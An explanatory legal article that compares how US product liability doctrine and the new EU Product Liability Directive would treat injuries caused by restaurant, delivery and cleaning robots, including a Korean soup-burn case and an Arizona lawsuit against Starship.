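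The Pocheon family's claim falls under Korean law, and a recent Korean judgment suggests they may have to prove that the restaurant was at fault. *Burned by Hot Ginger Tea, But the Cafe Doesn't Have to Pay* (Korean Law Demystified!, 2026) describes the case, in which a customer suffered second-degree burns when ginger tea spilled from a lidded paper cup. She lost because the accident alone did not establish that the café was at fault. The family has a better case than she did, since the restaurant's robot was still carrying the soup when it spilled and CCTV footage shows the collision.

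## Claims against the maker under United States law

A customer who can't show that the restaurant was careless may still have a claim against the robot's maker. Most American states apply strict liability, under which the customer must show a defect but not carelessness. The rule comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), under which a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" must pay for the harm. The section mentions only users and consumers, but courts soon let bystanders sue as well, so a child whom a robot hits in an aisle needs no contract. A few states, including Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia, never adopted strict product liability. There the customer relies on negligence or on breach of a warranty, which is a promise about the goods that the seller made or that the law implies.

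### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow at least in part, recognises three kinds of defect. A robot has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. If one tray robot leaves the factory with a tilted lidar and fails to detect people whom other units would detect, its maker is liable even if it carefully inspected every unit. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design, so every unit has it. A robot has a warning defect if its maker leaves out reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

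Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. For designs and warnings, courts usually ask which risks the maker could foresee and which precautions were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. Nothing suggests that the robot in the Korean burn case differed from others of its model, and its open trays were presumably part of the design, so an American claim against the maker would concern design and warnings.

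### Two tests for a defective design

The consumer expectation test, which resembles the European one, treats a design as defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win under either test, and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The claimant's burden is much heavier in Texas, where the claimant must prove that a safer alternative design was feasible when the product left the maker's hands and would have prevented the injury or greatly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness.

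In July 2026, Arizona's supreme court clarified the state's rules on defective products in *Maywald v. Toyota* (Beene, 2026). A driver fell asleep in a Toyota 4Runner, crossed the centre line and seriously injured Shawn Maywald, who argued that the car was defective because it had no lane departure warning. The court unanimously ruled for Toyota. It held that a claimant must prove both that the product was defective, meaning unsafe for normal use, and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. The two design tests apply only to the second requirement, and Maywald's claim failed on the first because normal driving requires a driver who is awake. The court added that the risk-utility test weighs the risks and benefits of the product as sold. Evidence of a safer alternative can inform that weighing but cannot replace it, since makers would otherwise have to fit every feasible safety feature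 or risk liability.

A robot maker would cite *Maywald* against a claim that its machine should have had a better camera, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The Arizona Supreme Court's own summary (2026) describes lane warnings as a help to drivers, who must still stay awake and control the car. A tray robot has no driver, and detecting people and stopping for them is part of its normal operation. A robot that fails at this is more like a car with bad brakes than a car without an optional alarm. The maker has a better argument about lids, because waiters load the trays and could cover the bowls themselves.

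### The soup robot under both tests

Many courts reserve the consumer expectation test for products whose safety people can judge from experience. That may deny the burned boy what seems like the easier route, since no engineer has to tell a jury that diners expect a machine carrying scalding soup not to run into a child. *Jauregui v. PACCAR, Inc* (2026), an unpublished federal decision by the Ninth Circuit under Arizona law, involved a truck driver who died after his truck's collision-avoidance system failed to warn him or brake for a stalled vehicle. His widow relied on passages in the operator's manual to show what consumers expect. The manual also warned that the system might occasionally miss a vehicle, and she lost. The court contrasted such systems with seat belts, which people use daily and understand.

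Tray robots probably fall between the two. Many diners have encountered one, but few have seen one react to a child who steps out suddenly. Bear Robotics' warning that strong light can disturb its robot's perception would help the company much as the truck manual helped the defendants, although diners don't receive the manual. Advertising can work against a maker. Avride, which makes pavement delivery robots, says on its website that "collisions with people and obstacles are out of the question", according to the Miami Herald. A jury could take that as the standard the robot had to meet.

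*Maywald* lists seven factors for the risk-utility test, including the product's usefulness, the likelihood and seriousness of injury, the obviousness of the danger, and the maker's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive.

On these factors, the open trays are the weakest part of the design. Burns are serious, and hotel delivery robots already carry goods in closed compartments, so it is hard to argue that enclosing the trays is infeasible. The maker can respond that doors slow service and that an open robot is safe for cold plates. That argument would be stronger if the maker had told restaurants to use the robot only for cold plates.

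A claim that a robot failed to detect a child can be hard to support, because a walking child's legs normally cross the single plane that a low-mounted lidar scans. The lack of a 3D camera matters if the robot hits an outstretched arm. The Pocheon robot may well have detected the boy and kept going, or braked too late. The family's complaint would then concern how the software responds to a person nearby.

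The family could propose a lower speed as a simple way to shorten the stopping distance. Halving the speed from one metre per second would add 20 seconds to a 20-metre delivery, or less if the robot slowed only near people, so the robot would be only slightly less useful. The family would still have to show that the slower robot would have stopped in time.

There are limits to how much safety a court can demand. Hubbard (2014) points out in *Sophisticated Robots* that makers have traditionally protected people by fencing robots off or making them stop when anyone comes near, which makes the robots much less useful. A tray robot that stopped whenever a person was within two metres would rarely reach a table at lunchtime.

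A manual telling restaurants to keep children out of the aisles would do little to protect the maker, because children have to walk to the toilet and a family restaurant cannot realistically obey. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a maker should also remove a danger through design where it reasonably can, instead of warning about it. A warning not to load uncovered liquids hot enough to scald would be more useful. If the manual lacked one, the family would have a warning claim, but they would also have to show that the restaurant would have followed the warning. Many states presume that it would have, unless the maker proves otherwise.

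### When the robot learned its behaviour from data

The *Restatement (Third)* normally requires anyone alleging a design defect to show a reasonable alternative design. This is easier for a physical part, such as a lid, than for behaviour that a robot learned from data. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until it labels example pictures correctly, so no single line of code explains why a robot failed to detect a child. But the maker chose the training examples, the tests before release, the confidence level at which the software classifies a shape as a person, and what the robot does when confidence is low, and a claimant can propose alternatives to those choices.

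It takes evidence to show whether a robot would be better designed if it needed less certainty before stopping. Suppose a maker's robots meet a child in their path 1,000 times a year and fail to detect the child in 50 of those cases. A more sensitive setting would cut the misses to 10 but raise needless hard stops from 2,000 to 20,000. If one needless stop in 1,000 splashes somebody, the new setting prevents 40 collisions but causes 18 more splashes. If one in 200 does, it causes 90 more splashes and is probably the worse design.

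Sandra Jauregui, the truck driver's widow, challenged a trade-off of this sort. The system's designers had allowed at most one false alert per 1,000 miles and one needless braking per 5,000 miles. The Ninth Circuit rejected her challenge, finding that she hadn't explained why the limits were unreasonable, shown that they departed from industry or regulatory norms, or identified a reasonable alternative.

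Proposing a retrained network is harder still. An expert would have to add training examples, such as small children turning round, run the robot's recorded sensor data through the old and new versions, and show that the new one brakes in time without doing worse elsewhere. That requires the maker's data, which the claimant can usually get only through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. An expert who skips this work risks having the opinion excluded. Jauregui's expert blamed a faulty algorithm because the system had not activated, but he had not reviewed its code, and the trial judge excluded that opinion.

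A sensible claimant would therefore propose changes around the network, such as a lower speed near people, which doesn't require the robot to recognise a child. The claimant might also call the failure a manufacturing defect because the maker never intended its robot to ignore children. But makers seldom intend design flaws either, and a court will probably resist that label when every robot runs the same network.

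The burden of proof can matter more than any of these arguments. Under California's *Barker* rule, the maker, which holds the data, has to justify the design. In Arizona, since *Maywald*, a claimant must prove the defect separately. JSH's *Product Liability Law* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes an Arizona rule similar to California's, but the guide predates that case.

### The malfunction rule

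A claimant without the robot's code can rely on section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)*. Under that section, a jury may infer a defect without identifying it if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by something else. For example, a claimant whose new refrigerator catches fire does not have to find the faulty wire. An older rule, res ipsa loquitur, allows a similar inference of carelessness in negligence cases.

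The rule best suits accidents for which a defect is the natural explanation, such as a robot running into an adult who has been standing still in good light, or spinning round and throwing its tray. A collision with a child who steps out at the last moment is weak evidence of a defect, because a robot without one would hit the child too. The Pocheon footage would help the family if it showed the robot approaching for several seconds without slowing down.

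An unexplained failure is also weaker evidence of a defect when the product is old or has been handled by others. In *Jauregui*, the widow also sued the maker of the stalled truck, arguing that a truck that stalls without explanation must be defective. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that an unexplained failure may establish a defect in a new or lightly used product, such as a boat that broke apart after about ten hours of use. But this truck had covered about 121,000 miles in some three years without stalling. A restaurant robot may have made thousands of trips while staff wiped its sensors and moved the chairs around it, and its maker is likely to argue that something like grease on a lens caused the failure.

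The argument from age is less convincing for software. Code does not wear out as brakes do, and a flaw present on the first day may appear only two years later, when a child approaches from an unusual angle. If a robot misbehaves soon after a software update, that should also count against the maker, because the update makes the robot in one respect a new product.

### Software, rentals, parts and updates

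A robot is a product, and courts generally treat the software inside a machine as part of it. It is less certain that standalone software is a product, because the *Restatement (Third)* defines a product mainly as tangible property. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long exchanges with chatbots sued the company behind them. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned flaws in the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other trial courts have disagreed about whether product liability law covers apps. A Florida state court treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product in 2022, while a California judge rejected product liability claims against social media companies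 in 2023 but let negligence claims continue.

The dispute over whether software is a product would matter to a shopper hit by a Sam's Club scrubber. Tennant sells the complete machine, so it is strictly liable for defects in the parts it bought, including Brain Corp's software. If Tennant were bankrupt, the shopper would have to sue Brain Corp directly, and Brain Corp could argue that its software is not a product. The shopper could still sue for negligence.

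A component supplier is liable if its part was defective, or if it substantially took part in fitting the part into the finished product and the combination caused the harm. A company that sells an ordinary lidar built to its published specification is therefore usually not liable, even if the robot's maker should have added a camera. Brain Corp is more exposed to liability because its software steers the whole scrubber.

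A company that rents out robots faces much the same liability as one that sells them. New Jersey extended strict liability to a truck rental firm in *Cintrone v. Hertz* (1965), California did the same for commercial lessors in 1970, and the *Restatement (Third)* treats lessors as distributors. A bank that only finances a lease is normally exempt. A subscription that bundles a robot with maintenance would probably count as a lease of a product, although the supplier might argue that it mainly sells a service.

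Some states protect sellers and rental firms from liability if they had no part in the design. Texas does, with exceptions, including when its courts have no jurisdiction over the manufacturer. This exception matters because many service robots come from Chinese or Korean companies. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey could not sue an English manufacturer there because the company had not directed its business at the state. In such cases, an American distributor may be the only realistic defendant.

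The law judges a product as it was when it left the maker's control, so later software updates fit awkwardly. If an update makes a robot faster and the robot then hits a customer, the customer can argue that the maker distributed a new and defective version. When the maker discovers a flaw after the sale, the *Restatement (Third)* may require it to warn owners if it can identify and reach them and the risk justifies the effort. A maker whose robots report to its servers can easily identify and reach owners. But the *Restatement* imposes no general duty to recall or repair.

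Two recent California rulings differ on whether companies owe a duty of care when they leave out or delay safety improvements. In *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck* (2025), a fatal crash case, the appeals court held that truck makers must use due care in deciding whether to install collision-avoidance systems, but it did not require the systems in every case (Legal Newsline). Federal crash investigators had urged 30 vehicle manufacturers to install them, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The California Supreme Court held that a company selling a non-defective drug owes its users no duty of care when it decides whether and when to market an allegedly safer one (Gibson Dunn, *California Supreme Court Holds That Drug Manufacturers Cannot Be Held Liable*, 2026).

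A robot maker that delays releasing a finished braking update would cite the drug case. The customer would answer that sending an update costs very little, while a new drug needs trials and approval. The customer would also argue that the ruling doesn't help a maker whose existing software is defective.

In federal court, a claimant generally cannot use a fix made after an accident to prove that the robot was defective. The court may admit the fix as evidence that it was feasible, if the maker disputes this. California's state courts admit evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases.

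### Can the restaurant be strictly liable for its robot?

Two New Jersey cases illustrate the difference between supplying a product and merely using one. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), a hypodermic needle broke in a patient's jaw because of a hidden flaw. The court refused to hold the dentist strictly liable because the dentist used needles but did not sell them, and the state's supreme court affirmed the result in 1969. In *Newmark v. Gimbel's*, also in 1969, the supreme court allowed a strict liability claim by a woman whose hair and scalp were injured after a beauty parlour applied a permanent wave solution. The parlour had supplied the solution as part of the treatment and charged for it, and the court saw no reason to treat the parlour better than a shop that sold her the bottle.

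A restaurant's robot seems much more like the dentist's needle. The diner pays for soup and leaves without the robot, just as the patient left without the needle. In *Keen v. Dominick's Finer Foods* (1977), an Illinois appeals court likewise held that a supermarket was not strictly liable for a defective shopping cart, even though shoppers handle carts themselves. The restaurant does sell the soup, so it is strictly liable if the soup is defective, but soup served at its proper temperature ordinarily isn't defective.

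The customer can argue that the restaurant profits from the robot, chose its supplier and can spread the cost over thousands of meals. These reasons also applied to the dentist, though less strongly. A store would face a greater risk of liability if it rented robotic mobility carts to shoppers, which would make it a lessor, or if it sold robots under its own name.

### The Arizona suit against Starship

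A closely watched American lawsuit over a service robot arose from an incident on 22 September 2023 at Arizona State University in Tempe. Trudy Perez, then 73, was working there as a parking attendant when a six-wheeled Starship delivery robot crossed in front of her. She walked behind it and, according to the complaint, it suddenly reversed and knocked her down. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* quotes a police report, according to which the robot started to leave, then reversed towards her again while she was still on the ground. The officer recorded a cut on her arm, and doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, according to NBC News' *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

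Perez pleads strict product liability and negligence. She alleges that the software and sensors were defective, and that an unnamed remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her (FOX 10 Phoenix). Arizona requires delivery companies to have someone who monitors each robot and can take control. Starship blames Perez's own negligence, her pre-existing injuries and a third party (Carey 2026, *Can You Believe It?*). The case was pending in Maricopa County Superior Court in July 2026, and there seem to be no later reports of a ruling or settlement. The press coverage that month gives no filing date. Arizona normally allows two years for injury claims, so unless Perez sued well before then, Starship may have a time-limit defence that the press reports don't mention.

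The malfunction rule suits these facts unusually well, because there is no obvious explanation other than a defect when a robot backs into a person behind it. If a remote operator commanded the move, however, that would suggest negligence instead. Starship gave the police the robot's video, and the command log could show whether an operator was responsible.

The court in *Maywald* held that a negligent design claim fails if the claimant cannot prove a defect. If Perez fails to prove one, she loses both her strict liability claim and any claim that Starship designed the robot carelessly, but she can still argue that Starship operated it carelessly.

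Starship both made and operated the robot, so Perez does not have to choose between two defendants, but this may complicate her strict liability claim. Strict liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and Starship could argue that it only used its robot to provide a delivery service and never put it on the market. Her allegation that Starship treated the campus as a testing ground strengthens her negligence claim but could also support Starship's argument. A court might respond that a company should not escape strict liability by operating its products itself instead of distributing them.

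Perez was also at work when the robot hit her. Workers' compensation, insurance that pays injured employees regardless of fault, generally bars them from suing their employer but not an outside company such as Starship. A diner could sue the restaurant too, so Perez's case will do little to clarify how a store and a maker share the blame. In a separate suit, a cyclist in Austin, Texas, blames an Avride robot for a collision at a crossing. Avride denies the allegations and says the cyclist was negligent, according to KUSJ-FM.

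### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a law on product liability for AI. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, the bill that would change the doctrine most directly. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Businesses that only use a system would face claims mainly if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it. The bill would remove Brain Corp's argument that software isn't a product, but it would leave most restaurants' liability unchanged. It does not appear to have reached a floor vote.

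Lawmakers returned to AI liability in autumn 2026, focusing mostly on AI agents and large models. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would not help a customer burned by soup that a robot spilled. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft "CLAIM Act". *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. An injured diner is a third party, but the draft concerns harm by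 AI agents, and its definitions may not cover a tray robot.

Senate negotiators have also discussed making companies responsible for designing safe AI products, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would impose a duty of care and override state AI laws. The override matters to injured customers because their claims rest almost entirely on state law. If it covered only statutes written for AI, ordinary negligence and product claims would survive, but broader wording could take away claims that customers have today.

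In California, since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. A robot maker sued there can still dispute causation or blame the customer. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would go much further and make developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the models. It does not appear to have become law.

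## The EU Product Liability Directive, step by step

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, holds the manufacturers of defective products, and some of the businesses that bring them to market, strictly liable for injuries. A directive binds member states, not companies, so an injured customer sues in a national court under the national law that implements it. Under Article 3, that law may generally be neither stricter nor more lenient than the Directive. With this single set of rules, the EU has tried to avoid variation like that between Texas and California, which use different tests for a defective design. Article 2 leaves liability on other grounds to national law, so customers can still sue a careless store.

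### Which robots, and from which day

The new rules cover products that enter the EU market, or go into service there, after 8 December 2026. The 2024 text gave the date as 9 December, and the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products* (2024), still does. Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force only for products placed on the market before 9 December, so under the original text neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on the 9th. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) contains the wording of the correction, which the EU's Official Journal published on 7 May 2026.

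A business places a product on the market when it makes the first supply of that product in the Union. The rule applies to each individual machine, so the date of the accident and the model's release date do not matter. Suppose an importer sells a tray robot to a German dealer in November 2026, a restaurant rents it in March 2027, and it scalds someone in 2028. The 1985 rules apply. If the restaurant adds an identical robot that was first supplied in the Union in January 2027, the two robots fall under different rules.

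Robots already in use therefore stay under the 1985 regime. That regime also imposes strict liability on makers, but it lacks the new directive's duty to disclose evidence and its presumptions of defect. Victims can sue for up to ten years after the sale, so customers can bring claims under the old rules until December 2036. The Korean burn case would also fall under those rules if it had happened in the EU, because the robot was in use by 14 November 2026.

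A company puts a product into service when it is the first to use it commercially in the Union and nobody has sold it there before. Article 4 also treats a company that makes a product for its own use as its manufacturer. In the Arizona suit, Starship could argue that it only used its delivery robot and never sold it. Whether that argument would succeed in Arizona is an open question, but under these two rules it would fail in the EU.

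Article 4 lists software as a product. According to recital 13 of the March 2024 text (European Union, 2024), this applies however the supplier provides the software, including when it runs on a remote server. Brain Corp might argue in some American states that the software steering a supermarket's floor scrubber isn't a product, but it could not argue this in Europe.

It is harder to say which rules apply when a robot sold in 2024 receives new software in 2027. An ordinary update does not make it a new product, but a substantial modification might. Where product safety rules do not define that term, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk. The Directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly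 supplied when the change takes place, including when the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. On that view, a substantial update in 2027 would bring the robot under the new regime. But whether that regime applies depends on when the product was placed on the market, which Article 4 defines as its first supply, and this robot was first supplied in 2024.

A claimant could also argue that the update, as software, is itself a product that reached the market in 2027. The maker would answer that Article 4 treats updates as components of the robot. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, will probably have to decide.

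### Which harm

Any natural person can claim, including a bystander who never bought anything. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Compensation covers resulting financial losses, such as treatment costs and lost wages, as well as pain and suffering to the extent national law allows. If a scrubbing robot crushes a shopper's phone, she can claim for it even if she sometimes answers work emails on it. She will also no longer bear the first 500 euros of property damage herself (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

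The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses in an article on AI agents that handle money. A customer who misses a flight because a stalled robot blocked the exit gets nothing from the maker under these rules. The restaurant, usually a company and not a natural person, gets nothing for lost trade either. But an insurer that has paid an injured person's medical bills and taken over the claim can sue. In countries where public health insurers pay for most burn treatment, they may well be more persistent claimants than the injured customers.

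### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks either the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the safety that EU or national law requires. The first test is objective, so it does not matter how much the injured diner knew about robots. The legal requirements come from the EU's safety law for machines and AI.

The court must consider all the circumstances. Article 7 names several, and some of them bear directly on service robots:

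- the robot's design, labelling and instructions, and any use that the maker could reasonably foresee
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after the sale
- the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, such as a lift or a kitchen ordering system
- any recall, and any relevant safety requirement, including cybersecurity
- the needs of the group for whom the maker intends the product

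Whether a robot is defective can depend on how it learns after sale. Suppose a robot that adjusts its routes with experience finds that cutting the corner by the toilets saves four seconds a trip, and six months later it hits someone coming out of the door. The maker cannot blame the restaurant's premises for the habit. The public is entitled to expect a learning robot to stay safe as it learns, so a design that allowed the habit may be defective.

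The new directive also changes the date by which a court judges a product's safety. Under the 1985 directive, this was the date the maker put the product into circulation. Under the new one, if the maker keeps control of the product after the sale, it is the date that control ends, and a maker has control for as long as it can supply software updates. A court may therefore judge a connected robot sold in 2027 by what people could expect in 2031. However, a product is not defective merely because someone later sells a better one, so a new model with a 3D camera does not by itself make an older model without one defective.

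Unlike claimants in Texas, claimants in the EU do not have to prove that a safer alternative design existed, but they will often want to. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a crash, Germany's Federal Court of Justice used a test close to the American risk-utility test. It asked whether a safer design had been technically possible and whether the maker could reasonably have been expected to adopt it, given the cost and the danger.

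In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court of Justice held that if devices in a group have a significantly raised risk of failure, a court may treat every device in the group as defective without the claimant having to prove that their own device had the fault. Robots of one model share their software, so the reasoning seems to fit them. But the Court emphasised how much patients depend on such implants, and a maker of tray robots would argue that customers don't depend on its machines to stay alive.

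### Who is liable

Article 8 starts with the manufacturer, meaning the company that develops or produces the robot, has someone else design or produce it, or puts its own name on it as the manufacturer. The manufacturer is also liable for defective parts that it built in or allowed others to add, and so is whoever made the part. If Brain Corp's software makes a Tennant scrubber defective, an injured shopper in Lyon could claim full compensation from either company, and the two would then divide the cost between them.

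If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative the manufacturer has appointed are liable alongside it. If the EU has no importer or representative, the victim can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a business that stores, packs or dispatches goods for others. According to EU Reporter, the European Commission says this ensures that victims can always claim from a business in Europe. Customers in the United States have no such assurance, because a US court may lack jurisdiction over a foreign manufacturer.

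If a restaurant orders a robot directly from a factory in Shenzhen, an injured customer may have nobody in the EU to sue under the Directive, unless the factory appointed a representative or used a European warehouse. An importer is someone who places a product from a third country on the Union market, which means supplying it to somebody. The restaurant only received the robot, so it is probably not an importer. Article 8 allows member states to run compensation schemes for victims without a solvent defendant, but does not require them to.

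Distributors, the dealers further down the supply chain, can be liable only if no liable business in the EU can be identified. The injured person may then ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. A robot rental firm is probably a distributor, because supplying a product for use counts even without a sale. It is therefore better off than an American rental firm, which can be strictly liable as a lessor. A rental firm that imports the robots from China itself is liable from the start as an importer.

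### Why the restaurant usually isn't liable

The Directive's list does not include businesses that merely use a product. The leading authority is the Court of Justice's judgment of 21 December 2011 in *Dutrueux* (C-495/10). In October 2000, a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned 13-year-old Thomas Dutrueux during an operation at the university hospital in Besançon. French administrative courts hold public hospitals liable for equipment that fails, even when the hospital is not at fault. The hospital argued that this was incompatible with the 1985 directive, which in its view made the mattress's producer liable instead.

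The Court held that the 1985 directive did not govern the hospital's liability. A hospital that uses a product to treat patients is not part of the chain that makes and markets it, so it is neither the producer nor a supplier. France was therefore free to hold the hospital strictly liable under its own law, as long as the patient, the hospital or both could still bring a claim against the producer under the directive.

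A restaurant's robot resembles the hospital's mattress in *Dutrueux* because the restaurant uses it to serve soup and the diner never acquires it. The Court has not yet applied *Dutrueux* to the new text, but the new definitions suggest the same result, since a distributor must belong to the supply chain and make the product available on the market. The ruling also helps customers because the French rule that makes the keeper of a thing liable without fault can still apply to restaurants, and another country could introduce a similar rule for robots without breaching the Directive.

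Three kinds of conduct can still bring a store within the Directive. The most likely is branding, since restaurants like to put their logo on the robot. In a 2022 case about a Philips-branded coffee machine that caught fire, the Court held that a company which puts its name on a product, or lets another do so, presents itself as the producer even if a subsidiary made the product. A restaurant could reply that its logo on a robot, like its logo on a delivery van, does not suggest to diners that it made the machine. It would also have a defence under Article 11 if it had only decorated a robot it bought, because a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A chain that has a robot built to its own specification and then uses it in its restaurants has no such defence.

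A store may also become liable by substantially modifying the robot without the maker's authorisation. Choosing a speed from the maker's menu is not a substantial modification, because the maker foresaw it, but bolting on a tall rack for soup pots or rigging a floor scrubber to carry plates might be. Under Article 8, the modifier is liable only if it then makes the product available on the market or puts it into service. Read literally, that would exempt the restaurant, since Article 4 defines putting into service as the first use of a product not previously placed on the market, and this robot had already been sold. A court would more likely treat the rebuilt robot as a new product that the restaurant was the first to use, because otherwise the rule would hardly ever apply to businesses that modify their own equipment. Even then, the store can avoid liability if the defect lay in a part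 it had not modified.

The last possibility is a store that counts as a distributor and cannot name its supplier. A mall that supplies robots to its tenants is probably a distributor, and so is a supermarket that lends shoppers self-driving mobility carts, because free supply counts too. A restaurant that uses robots only in its own business is not a distributor. The mall or supermarket can avoid liability by producing the supplier's invoice within the month.

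### Getting the evidence

Once a claimant in court has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. For a tray robot, this could include the sensor log, the software version in use at the time of the injury, test results and reports of earlier collisions. The court may order the defendant to present this evidence in an easily understandable form, which helps claimants who cannot interpret a raw lidar file. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them.

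American lawyers would regard disclosure under Article 9 as a modest version of discovery, but it is a considerable change in Germany, where a party ordinarily has to bring its own proof and has few ways to search the other side's files. The order binds only the defendant, so if the family sues only the maker, it must rely on national procedure to seek the restaurant's camera footage. Article 9 also doesn't require anyone to have recorded the data in the first place.

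### The presumptions

Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It also lists five presumptions that help the claimant.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
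| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Claims about a robot's perception will often depend on the presumption in the last row. Explaining why a neural network failed to detect a child is technically complex, and the claimant has to show only that a defect is likely. In Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be convinced of a fact, this lowers the standard of proof considerably. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption adds little there unless "likely", which the Directive does not define, means less than an even chance.

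### The defences and the time limits

Even if the product is found defective, a defendant can rely on the defences in Article 11. It can show that it did not place the product on the market, that the defect came from complying with legal requirements, or that the defect probably arose only after the sale. A component maker can also show that the defect came from the finished robot's design or the robot maker's instructions. As in America, this defence helps a firm that supplied a standard lidar.

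A maker can still defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the robot left the factory, as with worn brakes or a sensor that kitchen staff bent. Under the 1985 directive, a maker could also use this defence when a later update made a safe robot dangerous. The new directive removes the defence where the cause was within the maker's control and lay in software, including updates, a lack of updates needed for safety, or digital services such as remote route planning. If the maker supplied a safety update and the restaurant never installed it, the recitals treat the lapse as outside the maker's control.

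The development risk defence protects a maker that proves nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the knowledge usual in the industry. A maker that never tested its robot with small children who suddenly turn round would struggle to use this defence, because anyone could have run that test. Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence under certain conditions.

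The customer has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable business. If a family learns only from a recall that the robot's braking software was faulty, the period may start then. National rules on suspending the period continue to apply. In France it does not normally run against a child, but Article 17 would still prevent a boy burned at four from waiting until adulthood to sue, because the right to compensation expires ten years after the sale of the robot. The limit is 25 years for injuries that take long to appear. Someone injured by a robot sold nine and a half years earlier has six months to start proceedings. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

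### The Korean burn case under the Directive

Suppose the same accident happens in a restaurant in Cologne, with a robot that the maker first sold in the EU in 2027. The family might sue over the open trays, the collision, or both.

The complaint about the trays falls under Article 7. The maker knew that restaurants serve soup, so carrying it was a foreseeable use, and diners may reasonably expect that a machine moving among them will not spill near-boiling liquid on anyone who bumps into it. The claim is stronger if the manual or advertising showed soup bowls on the trays. The maker would argue, as it would in America, that the restaurant could have covered the bowls. A court would probably find this a close question, and a clear warning against carrying uncovered hot liquids might decide it in the maker's favor.

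The presumption for obvious malfunctions does not help the family with the trays, because a shelf that holds an open bowl until something knocks it is working as the maker designed it. The lack of a lid is a design choice, and the family must prove that this choice made the robot defective. They cannot easily claim that proving this is excessively difficult, since it does not require an expert in machine learning. Once they prove the defect, the court will presume that it caused the burn, because a scald is the kind of injury one would expect from uncovered soup.

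For the collision, the result depends on which press account is right. If the robot kept approaching, as 민 reports, and the footage shows it rolling towards a child in clear view for three seconds, the family has a good case for an obvious malfunction, because the robot is supposed to stop for people. If the boy walked into it, as The Korea Daily reports, and closed the last 30 centimetres in half a second, even a robot without any fault would have hit him. If the facts lie between these accounts, the family would ask for the sensor log under Article 9. A refusal would raise a presumption of defect, and a log that is hard to interpret would support the argument that proof is excessively difficult.

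None of the defences in Article 11 seems to fit the trays. The open design was there from the start, no law required it, and the risk of soup spilling has long been known.

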